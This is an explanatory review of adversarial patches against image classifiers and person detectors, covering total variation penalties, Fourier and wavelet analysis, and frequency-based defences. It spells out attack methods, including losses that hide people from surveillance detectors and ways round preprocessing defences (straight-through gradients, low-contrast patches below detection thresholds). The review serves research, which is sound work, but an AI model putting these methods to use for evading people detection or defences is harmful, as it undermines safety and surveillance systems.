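# Smoothness and Total Variation Penalties in Adversarial Patches, and Frequency-Based Defences Against Them

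## What is an adversarial patch, and what makes an image high-frequency?

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image, often printable, whose pixels an attacker optimises to make a vision model make a mistake. The model may be a classifier, which gives a whole picture one label, or an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels each box. Patches optimised without constraints tend to look like coloured noise. Many attackers therefore add a total variation (TV) penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting patches are smoother and easier to print. To find noisy patches, defenders search an image for regions with unusually strong fine detail, then blur or mask those regions before the model runs.

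### Patches and imperceptible noise

The earliest attacks on image models made changes too small for a person to notice. Given an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that the model gets wrong, subject to $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. This condition lets the attacker change every pixel in the image, but no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. A typical $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. The attacker needs control of the digital image itself, which is why *DPatch* (2018), an early paper on patches against detectors, calls such attacks infeasible against web cameras and autonomous vehicles.

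A patch attacker works under the opposite limits. In the definition that *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) gives, the attacker may alter a restricted region arbitrarily, with no bound on how far a pixel moves, and must leave the rest of the image alone. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, express this with a mask. In slightly different letters from theirs,

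$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $p$ holds the patch pixels, $m$ is a grid with ones inside the patch area and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original image remains, and where it is 1 the patch replaces it.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of a patch that works in any scene. They photographed a banana on a table, which the classifier VGG16 labelled "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker next to the banana, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They argue that a classifier must choose one label for a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to detect the most salient item, and the optimised sticker is more salient than any real object.

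Classifiers newer than VGG16 still lose much of their accuracy to patches, even with purpose-built defences. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) introduces a vision transformer with a filter meant to suppress patches. The model correctly labelled 79.8% of clean ImageNet images, but 46.3% with four patches in the corners, each covering 1% of the image.

### Patches against object detectors

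An attacker has more to defeat in a detector, because it produces many candidate boxes for each image and a patch that dominates only one leaves the others unaffected. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes each candidate by the coordinates of its box, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for every class. The detector multiplies the objectness score by the class score to get its confidence in the box.

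Attackers have pursued different goals here. The patch in *DPatch* draws attention to itself, so that the detector reports an object of the attacker's chosen class. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, wanted the reverse, a cardboard square of about 40 cm that makes the person holding it vanish from the output of the detector YOLOv2. They tried lowering the score for the class "person", lowering the objectness score, and lowering the product of the two. On a test set of pedestrian photographs they then counted recall, the share of people whom the detector still found:

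| Patch on each person | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Optimised against the class score | 77.58 |
| Optimised against the product | 39.31 |
| Optimised against objectness | 26.46 |

The 100% is guaranteed because the same detector supplied the reference boxes. The random noise row matters more because it shows that noise alone hides few people and that most of the effect comes from the optimisation.

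### Optimising a patch over many scenes

An attacker who optimises a patch for one photograph gets a patch that works in that photograph. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed the general problem, which is that adversarial images tend to lose their effect once the camera moves or the light changes. Their remedy, expectation over transformation, puts those changes inside the optimisation. Brown and colleagues adapted it to patches aimed at a target label:

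$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big], \qquad \hat p = \arg\max_p J(p)$$

- $p$ is a candidate patch and $\hat p$ the one that the optimiser finally returns.
- $x$ is a background image, drawn at random from a training set $X$.
- $t$ is a transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, drawn from a distribution $T$.
- $l$ is a position in the image, drawn from a distribution $L$.
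- $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the image that results from transforming the patch by $t$ and pasting it into $x$ at $l$.
- $\hat y$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\Pr(\hat y \mid \cdot)$ the probability that the classifier gives it.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all those random draws, and $J(p)$ is the score that the patch earns on that average.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the optimiser estimates it. At each step it draws a batch of images, transformations and positions, pastes the patch in, runs the model, and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each patch pixel to raise the score. It changes the pixel values slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with a new batch. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

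For a detector, the attacker minimises a score instead. Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 on their photographs to find the people. They rotated the current patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaled it, added noise, shifted its brightness and contrast, and pasted it onto each person. They then optimised the patch to lower the highest objectness score in the image. Their full loss also contained a weighted TV term and a weighted non-printability score, which penalises colours far from those a printer can reproduce. Every operation between the patch and the score has to be differentiable so that the gradient can be computed for the patch's pixels.

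The method works well for the transformations that the attacker has included. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, Athalye and colleagues made the 2015-era classifier InceptionV3 assign the target label under 96.4% of random transformations on average, and it classified their 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. In general, though, a wider range of transformations requires a larger change to the image. This is a much bigger problem for an attacker whose changes must be imperceptible than for one who uses a patch, whose pixel values are limited only by what a screen or printer can show.

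### Spatial frequency on a pixel grid

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness or colour alternates across an image. The table gives one row from each of three small grids, eight pixels wide, with brightness running from 0 to 7. In the checkerboard, every second row starts with 7 instead of 0.

| Grid | One row of pixels | Step between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Flat square | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 0 |
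| Slow ramp | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 | 1 |
| One-pixel checkerboard | 0 7 0 7 0 7 0 7 | 7 |

The flat square has no alternation, so its frequency is zero. The ramp rises once across the whole width, so its frequency is low. The checkerboard completes a full cycle every two pixels, which is the highest frequency a pixel grid can represent. The ramp and the checkerboard have the same darkest and lightest values, so strong contrast alone does not make an image high-frequency. A checkerboard of 3s and 4s has the same frequency as one of 0s and 7s, but a seventh of the amplitude. A defence that looks for large amounts of fine detail is sensitive to both frequency and amplitude.

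Frequency measured in pixels also depends on the patch's distance from the camera. As a printed patch moves away, its stripes cover fewer pixels and their frequency in the image rises, until the camera can no longer resolve them. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) therefore note in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that the same adversarial pattern can fall in different frequency bands at different distances.

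### Fourier, cosine and wavelet transforms

A transform rewrites the pixels as a list of weights, or coefficients, on a fixed set of patterns. The Fourier, cosine and wavelet transforms use different patterns, but all three are reversible, so the coefficients contain the same information as the pixels.

The discrete Fourier transform uses waves that run across the entire image, and gives each wave's amplitude and phase (how far the wave is shifted). For the checkerboard row above, only two coefficients are non-zero, one for the average brightness and one for the fastest possible alternation. For the ramp, the fastest wave has 38% of the amplitude of the slowest, because the transform treats a row as if it repeated forever, so the drop from the last pixel, 7, back to the first, 0, counts as a sharp edge. The discrete cosine transform uses only cosine waves and treats the row as mirrored at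 its ends, which removes the false edge and reduces the ramp's figure to below 1%.

Neither the Fourier transform nor the cosine transform directly shows where a pattern is in an image. If a small noisy square on a grey image moves from the top left corner to the bottom right, the Fourier amplitudes stay the same. Only the phases change, and the change is spread across all the waves. The cosine coefficients do change, but no single coefficient corresponds to a location.

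The discrete wavelet transform (DWT) represents an image using short, localised patterns. Zhang and colleagues chose it over the Fourier transform because patches are local disturbances. At each level, a low-pass filter produces a coarse copy of the image and a high-pass filter collects the detail that the coarse copy lacks. The transform keeps every second value of each, then repeats the procedure on the coarse copy. In two dimensions, each level yields three grids of detail coefficients (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), each half as wide and half as high as those of the level before. For the 416 by 416 pixel images that Zhang and colleagues used, the detail grids measure 208 by 208 at level 1 and 52 by 52 at level 3. With the simple Haar filters they chose, a level-3 coefficient describes one block of eight by eight pixels.

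A constant area gives zero detail at every level, so in the grey image with the noisy square, the large level-1 coefficients lie only at the grid positions that correspond to the square. A coefficient's level gives the scale of the detail, and its grid position gives the location, more precisely for fine detail than for coarse.

Fourier and cosine transforms can also recover location if the analyst slides a small window across the image and transforms the contents at each position separately. Strong high-frequency coefficients at a position show that the high-frequency content is there. The window size fixes the same spatial precision for all frequencies, whereas in a wavelet transform the precision changes from level to level.

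### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and must either query the model and observe its outputs or optimise the patch on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Brown and colleagues did the latter when they trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth, while *PatchCleanser* (2021) cites an attack that finds patches by reinforcement learning. Much work on printed patches mixes the two settings. In the threat model of *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), for instance, the attacker designs the patch with complete knowledge of one person detector, but the patch is also expected to work on unknown ones. Patches do not always transfer well. Thys and colleagues reported that their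 YOLOv2 patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, which has a different design.

When a model has a defence, the attacker's knowledge of that defence also matters. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies patches that hide cars from aerial cameras, uses patches made without knowledge of the defence to judge whether it is practical, and patches optimised directly against it to judge whether it is robust. The second kind is an adaptive attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define this as an attack constructed after the defence is fully specified, in which the attacker takes advantage of everything known about it.

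Many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven seemed strong because their gradients were missing or misleading. They broke six of those completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all of the original papers had included some adaptive test. Those were mostly defences against small, norm-bounded changes, not patches, but a defence that stops existing patches may likewise fail against a new one designed to defeat it.

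Many defences preprocess the image with a step that has no useful gradient, such as compression with rounding. An attacker can still optimise through this step by using the straight-through estimator. The attacker applies the preprocessing step $g$ normally in the forward pass but treats it as the identity in the backward pass, because $g(x)\approx x$. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but they are usually good enough over many steps.

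### Adversarial training and the measures of success

Adversarial training (AT) changes the model instead of the image. An inner loop searches for the alteration that most increases the model's error, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. The model becomes more resistant to the kind of attack used in training, but may have little resistance to other kinds.

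Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result, such as a chosen label or a missed person. For detectors, researchers more often report AP50, which counts a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is at least 0.5. Average precision then combines, over all confidence thresholds, the share of predicted boxes that are correct and the share of objects that the detector finds. A strong attack raises the success rate and lowers AP50, so a high AP50 under attack is evidence that the defence works.

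Zhang and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN detector that had been adversarially trained against small whole-image noise, and found that it was still highly vulnerable to patches. Its AP50 for people was 95.96% on clean photographs. Two imperceptible attacks reduced this only slightly, to 93.31% and 94.38%, but a patch of the cardboard type reduced it to 55.46%, and a larger patch for T-shirts reduced it to 9.59%.

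### Two reasons to want a smooth patch

An attacker might smooth a patch so that it still works after being printed and photographed. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into digital design, manufacture, capture by a sensor and the attack itself. A patch can lose its effect during manufacture or capture, because printers shift colours and cameras blur detail that spans only a pixel or two. Brown and colleagues did not optimise their patch for printing, and suggest that this may be why it worked less well on a third-party phone application than in their digital tests.

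The other reason is to escape a defence that searches for noise. "Detection" here means the defence finding the patch, not the object detector finding the person. Looking harmless to people is a separate goal, for which Brown and colleagues made a version of their sticker in tie-dye colours.

The two aims need different experiments. Testing whether smoothing helps a patch survive printing and filming requires a printed patch and a camera but no defence, whereas testing whether it helps the patch evade a defence can be done with a digitally pasted patch. Success at one would not guarantee success at the other. A patch made of large, saturated blocks of colour could come through a printer and a camera almost intact and still produce large wavelet coefficients at the coarser levels, while a pale, low-contrast patch might fall below a defence's threshold but wash out in ordinary daylight.

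## Why do patches optimised without constraints look like coloured noise?

The basic attack does not reward smoothness, so an attacker who wants a smooth patch has to add a constraint or penalty for it. Four things plausibly contribute to the noise. The optimiser adjusts each pixel separately, networks respond to detail that people overlook, a small patch may need strong contrast to affect a whole scene, and ordinary photographs contain little fine detail for the noise to blend into. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Most experiments concern faint noise spread over an entire image, and only a few measure patches.

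### Separate updates for every pixel

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, optimised patches of 300 by 300 pixels, which gives 270,000 adjustable colour values. At each step, plain gradient descent changes every value according to its own gradient:

$$p_{ij} \leftarrow p_{ij} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is one colour value, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. If $L$ contains only the detector's score, it has no term that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, such as a dark pixel beside a light one.

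Optimisation-based attacks start from a noise patch, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Any part of that noise that doesn't affect the detector's score has a gradient of zero, so it remains in the finished patch.

Some common update rules also add roughness. Many whole-image attacks keep only the sign of each gradient and move every pixel by the same amount. A smooth run of gradients such as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 becomes −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, which has a sharp edge in the middle. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* when they tried to confine attacks to chosen frequencies, because the sign step moved some low-frequency content into higher bands. Adam, the optimiser that Zhang, Hu and colleagues used for their clothing textures, divides each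 pixel's step by the recent size of its gradient, which probably has a similar but milder effect.

The closest thing to a test of this explanation comes from whole-image attacks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that adjusts the compact code a generative model's decoder turns into an image, so the pixels change together. On 100 images, its perturbations lay mostly near zero frequency, while two attacks that adjusted pixels directly kept more high-frequency content. This fits the explanation, but the decoder has also learned what images usually look like, so it does more than tie neighbouring pixels together.

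Updating each pixel separately makes noise possible, but whether it appears also depends on the network. If a network responded only to broad shapes, neighbouring pixels would have similar gradients and the patch would change smoothly.

### Networks respond to fine detail

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) reports that people classify images mostly by their low-frequency content, whereas models can also use high frequencies. It also cites a finding that successful universal perturbations, which use one pattern for many images, are mainly high-frequency. Patches are usually universal too, but the finding concerns changes to the whole image.

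*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) traced the sensitivity to the design of convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the image, often only three pixels wide. The Fourier uncertainty principle means that a filter that is narrow in space cannot also be narrow in frequency. The paper proved for linear networks that concentrating each filter in a smaller area pushes more of the learned pattern's energy into high frequencies. In experiments on networks trained with filters from 3 to 32 pixels wide, the smaller filters also had a larger share of high-frequency energy.

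They also planted an artificial clue to the correct label in the low, medium or high frequencies of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny 32 by 32 pixel pictures. High test accuracy means that the network learned to use the clue. These are the results for the deeper version of each network:

| Network | Low-frequency clue (%) | Medium (%) | High (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sliding filters | 100.0 | 94.17 | 98.47 |
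| Sliding filters as wide as the image | 100.0 | 39.80 | 40.97 |
| Small filters, different at every position | 100.0 | 47.36 | 54.73 |
| Fully connected | 100.0 | 46.37 | 41.21 |

Every network could use the low-frequency clue, but only the convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the image, made full use of the clues at other frequencies. A network with small filters that differed from place to place did much worse, so small filters alone were not enough. Attacks on the convolutional network also had more high-frequency energy. The effect did not appear on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with no useful fine detail, so the training data matter as well as the network's design.

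This is the best-tested of the four explanations, though the tests used small classifiers and whole-image noise. The detectors that patch attackers usually target are also convolutional, so the mechanism should apply to them, but how much it affects a patch is unknown.

### Strong contrast in a small area

In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that a patch confined to a rectangle needs a strong pattern to outweigh the normal features around it. The argument is sensible, but they did not test it by varying the patch's size and measuring its contrast. Some indirect support comes from a defence that Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention, which limits the size of a network's internal feature vectors because these are usually larger where the patch is. Patches therefore provoke strong responses inside the network, but this does not necessarily mean that they need strong contrast in the pixels.

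Other results from the 2026 paper weigh against the argument. AdvTexture, an attack that covers a whole garment, has far more area than a cardboard square, yet its patterns were also much stronger than ordinary image content. The paper also tested patches whose pixel values were limited to between 0.415 and 0.585, a narrow range of greys and muted colours. These patches had lower wavelet amplitudes than ordinary content, and they still reduced a standard detector's AP50 from 96.34% to 58.78%. A defence was running, but the narrow range kept the patches below its threshold. Covering part of the person may explain some of that drop, since even random noise lowered the recall of Thys and colleagues' detector by about 13 points, but it probably doesn't explain most of it.

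A patch's need for enough contrast to outweigh the rest of the scene could explain its vivid colours, but cannot by itself explain why those colours change from one pixel to the next.

### Why the noise stands out

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have similar values. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* that the large amplitudes in an image's cosine transform are at low frequencies. Fine detail is mostly confined to edges and textures. These patterns explain why noise in a patch is conspicuous, but they do not cause an optimiser to produce it.

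The difference is easy to see in the smallest unit of the Haar wavelet transform, a block of two by two pixels. The horizontal coefficient is half the difference between the right and left columns, the vertical coefficient is half the difference between the bottom and top rows, and the diagonal coefficient is half the difference between the two diagonals. Two invented blocks, one from a gently shaded wall and one from a noisy patch, give these values:

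| Block | Top row | Bottom row | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.50, 0.52 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Noise | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.267 |

The noisy block has 40 times the detail of the wall, although both have an average brightness of about 0.5.

### The 2026 wavelet measurement

Zhang and colleagues applied this transform to real adversarial patterns from two attacks, AdvPatch (their name for the person-hiding attack of Thys and colleagues) and AdvTexture (cropped to patch size). For each attack, they made five patterns against the detector Faster R-CNN, each from a different random seed. For comparison, they took 16 random image patches from the Inria Person photographs.

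They averaged the sizes of the horizontal, vertical and diagonal coefficients at each of six levels. They divided the average at level $i$ by $2^i$ to make the levels comparable, because the Haar filters double the scale of the remaining image at every level. They then multiplied the results by 10 for display.

Both attacks had significantly higher amplitudes than the ordinary patches at the five finest levels. At the sixth level, AdvPatch and the ordinary patches were comparable. A level-5 coefficient describes a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so the attack patches contain strong patterns tens of pixels across as well as pixel-level grain. Physical attacks also create larger blocks of colour than whole-image noise does, according to the paper. "Coloured noise" is therefore a fair description of how these patches look to a person, but it describes their spectrum incompletely. The high amplitudes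 across levels also inspired the paper's defence, ASD, which looks for large coefficients at several scales.

They repeated the measurement on patterns optimised against a Faster R-CNN that had been adversarially trained on whole-image changes of up to 8/255. This time AdvPatch was significantly stronger than ordinary content at all six levels. They conclude that an attacker needs higher amplitude to fool such a detector, which seems right. The change at the coarsest level may also have another cause. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that adversarial training makes classifiers rely more on low frequencies, and that white-box attacks mostly use the frequencies a model relies on. A patch made against an adversarially trained detector might therefore put more of its energy into broad patterns.

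The comparison has limits. Sixteen random crops will include plenty of plain wall, pavement and clothing, so a patch that stands out from them might not stand out from a checked shirt or a printed poster. Both sets of patterns also targeted a single detector design.

### Did those patches have a TV penalty?

It is unclear whether these patches were really unconstrained. Thys and colleagues' original loss included a TV term, but the 2026 paper describes AdvPatch as having no "constraint on the patch texture". The 2026 paper could have left the TV term out, or kept it and not counted a mild preference for smoothness as a constraint.

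The 2026 patches somewhat more likely included a TV loss than not. A 2025 paper by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, with the same first author as the 2026 paper, describes AdvPatch as including both a TV loss and a non-printability score. If the 2026 patches included the TV loss too, the measurement probably understates how noisy an unconstrained patch would be, and it shows that a TV term at that weight leaves plenty of detail. If they did not, it directly measures unconstrained patches.

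Zheng and colleagues also examined patch spectra, though their general formula for making patches does include a TV term. They compared three ordinary attacks, including AdvPatch, with two naturalistic ones, which use generative models to make patches that look like everyday pictures. They found little difference in high-frequency content between the two groups.

This result complicates the simple explanation, because a person would call one patch noisy and the other a picture of a dog, yet their high-frequency content is similar. The TV term may have reduced the difference in high-frequency content by smoothing the ordinary patches. People may also see a patch as noise largely because it lacks any meaningful arrangement, which a histogram of frequencies does not capture.

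### Are adversarial signals inherently high-frequency?

The idea that adversarial patches are high-frequency comes mainly from research on whole-image noise. According to Maiya and colleagues, attackers wanted changes that people could not see, researchers assumed that such changes had to be high-frequency, and the early success of blurring and JPEG compression as defences seemed to confirm this. Most of those experiments used CIFAR-10.

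Low-frequency attacks are the most direct evidence that an adversarial signal doesn't need high frequencies. Long and colleagues describe an attack by Guo and colleagues that uses only the low-frequency components of an image and still works. They also cite Sharma and colleagues (not the Sharma group that wrote the 2022 patch survey), who found that adversarially trained models were less sensitive to high-frequency changes but still vulnerable to low-frequency ones.

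Maiya and colleagues argue that the frequencies that matter most in an adversarial perturbation depend on the dataset. They measured which cosine frequencies of a perturbation most influenced a classifier's output. For ordinary CIFAR-10 models, these were towards the high end. For models trained on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, which have larger and more varied pictures, they were in the low to middle range, even without adversarial training. They also tried removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, and accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Person detectors train on large photographs, so the ImageNet results are probably the better guide to them, and those results give less reason to expect a purely high-frequency attack.

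The frequencies an attack uses also depend on the network's design. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and relate the tiles to one another. The researchers removed the high frequencies from attacked images and then gradually restored them. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks first rose to around 40% as the images became clearer, then fell to zero as the mid- and high-frequency parts of the attack returned. With transformers, the damage began in the low and middle frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that attacks on transformers contained more low-frequency energy than attacks on a convolutional network of similar accuracy.

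Chen and colleagues also saw the convolutional pattern on Tiny ImageNet, where Maiya and colleagues had found mostly low to middle frequencies. These results conflict less than they seem to, because one experiment tests when restored detail starts to cause errors and the other measures the influence of each frequency. Both results leave a large role for middle frequencies.

Dividing the spectrum more finely gives a similar result. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used a wavelet method that repeatedly splits both the high- and low-frequency bands. After one split, the attack seemed to be in the high-frequency half. After further splits, the largest changes were in what they call the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands. They measured change by comparing each band of the attacked image with the same band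 of the original, so a small change can look large in a band with little content. Their attack experiments are more persuasive. Attacks that combined the lowest band with these intermediate ones succeeded 99% of the time on average, more often than attacks using any single band.

### A tendency, not a necessity

There is fairly clear evidence that attacking certain models with certain update rules often produces high-frequency whole-image noise, but that attacks can succeed without high frequencies. The preferred frequencies depend on the training data, the network and how the attacker represents the perturbation.

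The same conclusion is likely for patches, but there is less evidence for it. The low-contrast patches of Zhang and colleagues show that a patch can do considerable damage without large wavelet coefficients, but such a patch may still need fine detail, because a faint pattern can also be a fine one. Some physical attacks use no printed pattern. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) compares several of these by Fourier entropy, which is low when a few frequencies dominate. It gives 4.5 for a laser beam and 10.4 for a cast shadow, compared with 16.5 for its own imitation of natural damage to a surface. This evidence is also only suggestive, because entropy measures how widely a spectrum is spread, not how high its frequencies are.

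An optimiser without smoothness constraints will usually produce some fine detail, because convolutional detectors respond to it and the loss does not penalise it. Smoothing the patch will weaken the attack somewhat if this detail helps fool the detector, but very little if it is mostly left over from the starting noise. The share of detail that helps probably varies with the detector, and a patch made against a vision transformer may have less fine detail for smoothing to remove.

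## How does a total variation penalty smooth a patch?

A TV penalty raises the loss whenever neighbouring pixels differ, so the optimiser keeps fine detail only if it lowers the detector's score by more than it adds to the penalty. Noise left over from the starting patch doesn't help the attack, so even a small penalty will eventually remove it. The amount of useful detail lost depends on how the attacker measures the differences between pixels and how heavily the loss weights them.

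### From noise removal to eyeglass frames

In 1992, Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi proposed using TV to remove noise from images. A noisy image has a much higher TV than a clean one, so they looked for an image with low TV that still resembled the noisy original.

In 2015, Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi used TV for network inversion, which means reconstructing an image from the values a network computes internally. Many images, including noisy ones, produce nearly the same internal values, and the TV term steers the search towards those that look more like photographs. Patches are made in a similar way, and in both cases nothing discourages noise unless a penalty is added.

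Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used TV in 2016 to make printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition systems. Their attack is the earliest of the main physical attacks that Wei and colleagues list in their survey. Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022) say in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems* that the smoother frames were less conspicuous and easier to reproduce physically. Thys and colleagues took the formula from the eyeglass paper for their person-hiding patch, and attackers still use it. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to patches on car roofs that target detectors with both visible and infrared cameras.

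### The loss of Thys and colleagues

The full loss for the person-hiding patch has three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

- $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score that YOLOv2 gives to anything in the image, so lowering it hides the person.
- $L_{tv}=\sum\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is the total variation, added up over all the pixels of the patch. For each pixel, $a$ is the difference from the pixel below and $b$ the difference from the pixel to the right.
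- $L_{nps}$ is the non-printability score, which adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest colour that the printer can produce.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights of the two penalties.

The objectness term needs no weight of its own, because multiplying all three terms by the same number would not change which patch is best. If printability stays the same, a change to the patch that raises objectness by 0.01 lowers the loss if it reduces TV by more than $0.01/\beta$. Thys and colleagues chose the other two weights by experiment, and their paper doesn't give the values.

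Published values of $\beta$ would be hard to reuse for patches of different sizes, because the total variation sum grows with the size of the patch. In one colour channel of a 300 by 300 patch there are 179,400 pairs of neighbouring pixels. If the pixels are random values between 0 and 1, the average absolute difference is one third, so the sum is about 59,800. An objectness score can't exceed 1, so the attacker must either use a very small $\beta$ or divide the sum by the number of pixels.

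*TACO* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2025), which optimises camouflage for a simulated truck, divides the total variation sum by the number of pixels and uses a weight of 0.1. *Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024), which fills the background behind objects with an adversarial pattern, gives a weight of 9 and a formula with no division. At that weight, an undivided sum would far outweigh the attack loss, so the code probably averages as well. Weights from different papers are comparable only if both the formula and the scaling match.

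### Absolute, square-root and squared TV

Researchers use the name "total variation" for several formulas. With $a$ and $b$ as before, and a missing neighbour at the border counting as no difference, the three main ones are

$$TV_{abs}=\sum(|a|+|b|),\qquad TV_{root}=\sum\sqrt{a^2+b^2},\qquad TV_{sq}=\sum(a^2+b^2).$$

Thys and colleagues used the square-root form, and Lian and colleagues started from the squared form. The table compares all three forms on images of 4 by 4 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Each image has 12 horizontal and 12 vertical pairs of neighbouring pixels.

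| Image | Absolute | Square-root | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 24 | 18.7 | 24 |
| Checkerboard of 2 by 2 blocks | 8 | 7.4 | 8 |
| Left half black, right half white | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ramp from black to white | 4 | 4 | 1.33 |

In the one-pixel checkerboard, all 24 neighbouring pairs differ by 1. In the block version, each row and each column contains a single jump, for a total of eight. The half-and-half image has one jump in each of its four rows and none in its columns. Each row of the ramp runs 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1. Its three steps of 1/3 add up to 1 in the absolute form, but their squares add up to 1/3. The square-root form differs from the absolute form only at pixels where the horizontal and vertical differences are both non-zero, such as the corners of blocks.

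The last two rows of the table show the main difference between the formulas. Going from black to white adds 1 to the absolute TV of an image row, whether it takes one jump or a hundred small steps. If the attacker changes one column beside the edge of the half-and-half image to mid-grey, each image row has two steps of 0.5 instead of one step of 1. The absolute TV is still 4, but the squared TV falls from 4 to 2, so the squared penalty pushes the optimiser to keep softening the edge.

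Absolute and square-root TV allow sharp edges between flat regions, so they can remove noise from a photograph without blurring its outlines. Under either form, a patch's penalty can fall as its pixels merge into flat areas of colour with crisp borders, whereas the squared form favours gradual shading.

All three formulas also depend on contrast. Halving the contrast of a pattern halves its absolute TV and quarters its squared TV. In the low-contrast patches that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026, the pixel values spanned only 0.17. A one-pixel checkerboard with that contrast would have an absolute TV of 4.08 on the 4 by 4 grid, nearly the same as the half-and-half image in full black and white. A low TV can therefore mean that a pattern is either smooth or faint.

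### What TV does to each frequency

The link between TV and spatial frequency is easiest to derive for a single row of $N$ pixels $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$. Treat the row as a loop, so that the last pixel is next to the first. Let $X_k$ be the Fourier coefficient for the wave that completes $k$ cycles in the row:

$$X_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

Let $d_n=x_{n+1}-x_n$ be the differences between neighbours, and $D_k$ their Fourier coefficients. Shifting a row by one pixel multiplies each coefficient by $e^{2\pi ik/N}$. Subtracting the original row from the shifted one therefore gives

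$$D_k=(e^{2\pi ik/N}-1)\,X_k,\qquad |D_k|=2\,|\sin(\pi k/N)|\,|X_k|.$$

Parseval's theorem equates the energy of a row, the sum of its squared values, with the energy of its Fourier coefficients divided by $N$. For the squared form this gives an exact result:

$$TV_{sq}=\sum_n d_n^2=\frac1N\sum_k 4\sin^2(\pi k/N)\,|X_k|^2$$

The squared penalty is thus a weighted sum of the energy at each frequency. The weight is zero for the average brightness ($k=0$) and rises steadily with frequency, reaching 4 for the fastest wave.

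| Length of one cycle (pixels) | Weight in squared TV |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.586 |
| 16 | 0.152 |
| 32 | 0.038 |

A wave with a cycle of 32 pixels has about 1% of the weight of the finest wave with the same energy. In two dimensions, the weights for the horizontal and vertical frequencies add, so the one-pixel checkerboard has the highest weight, 8. The penalty therefore suppresses pixel-level grain but does little to remove broad, strong patterns. If the patches that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2026 had a TV term, this could help explain why they kept so much detail tens of pixels across.

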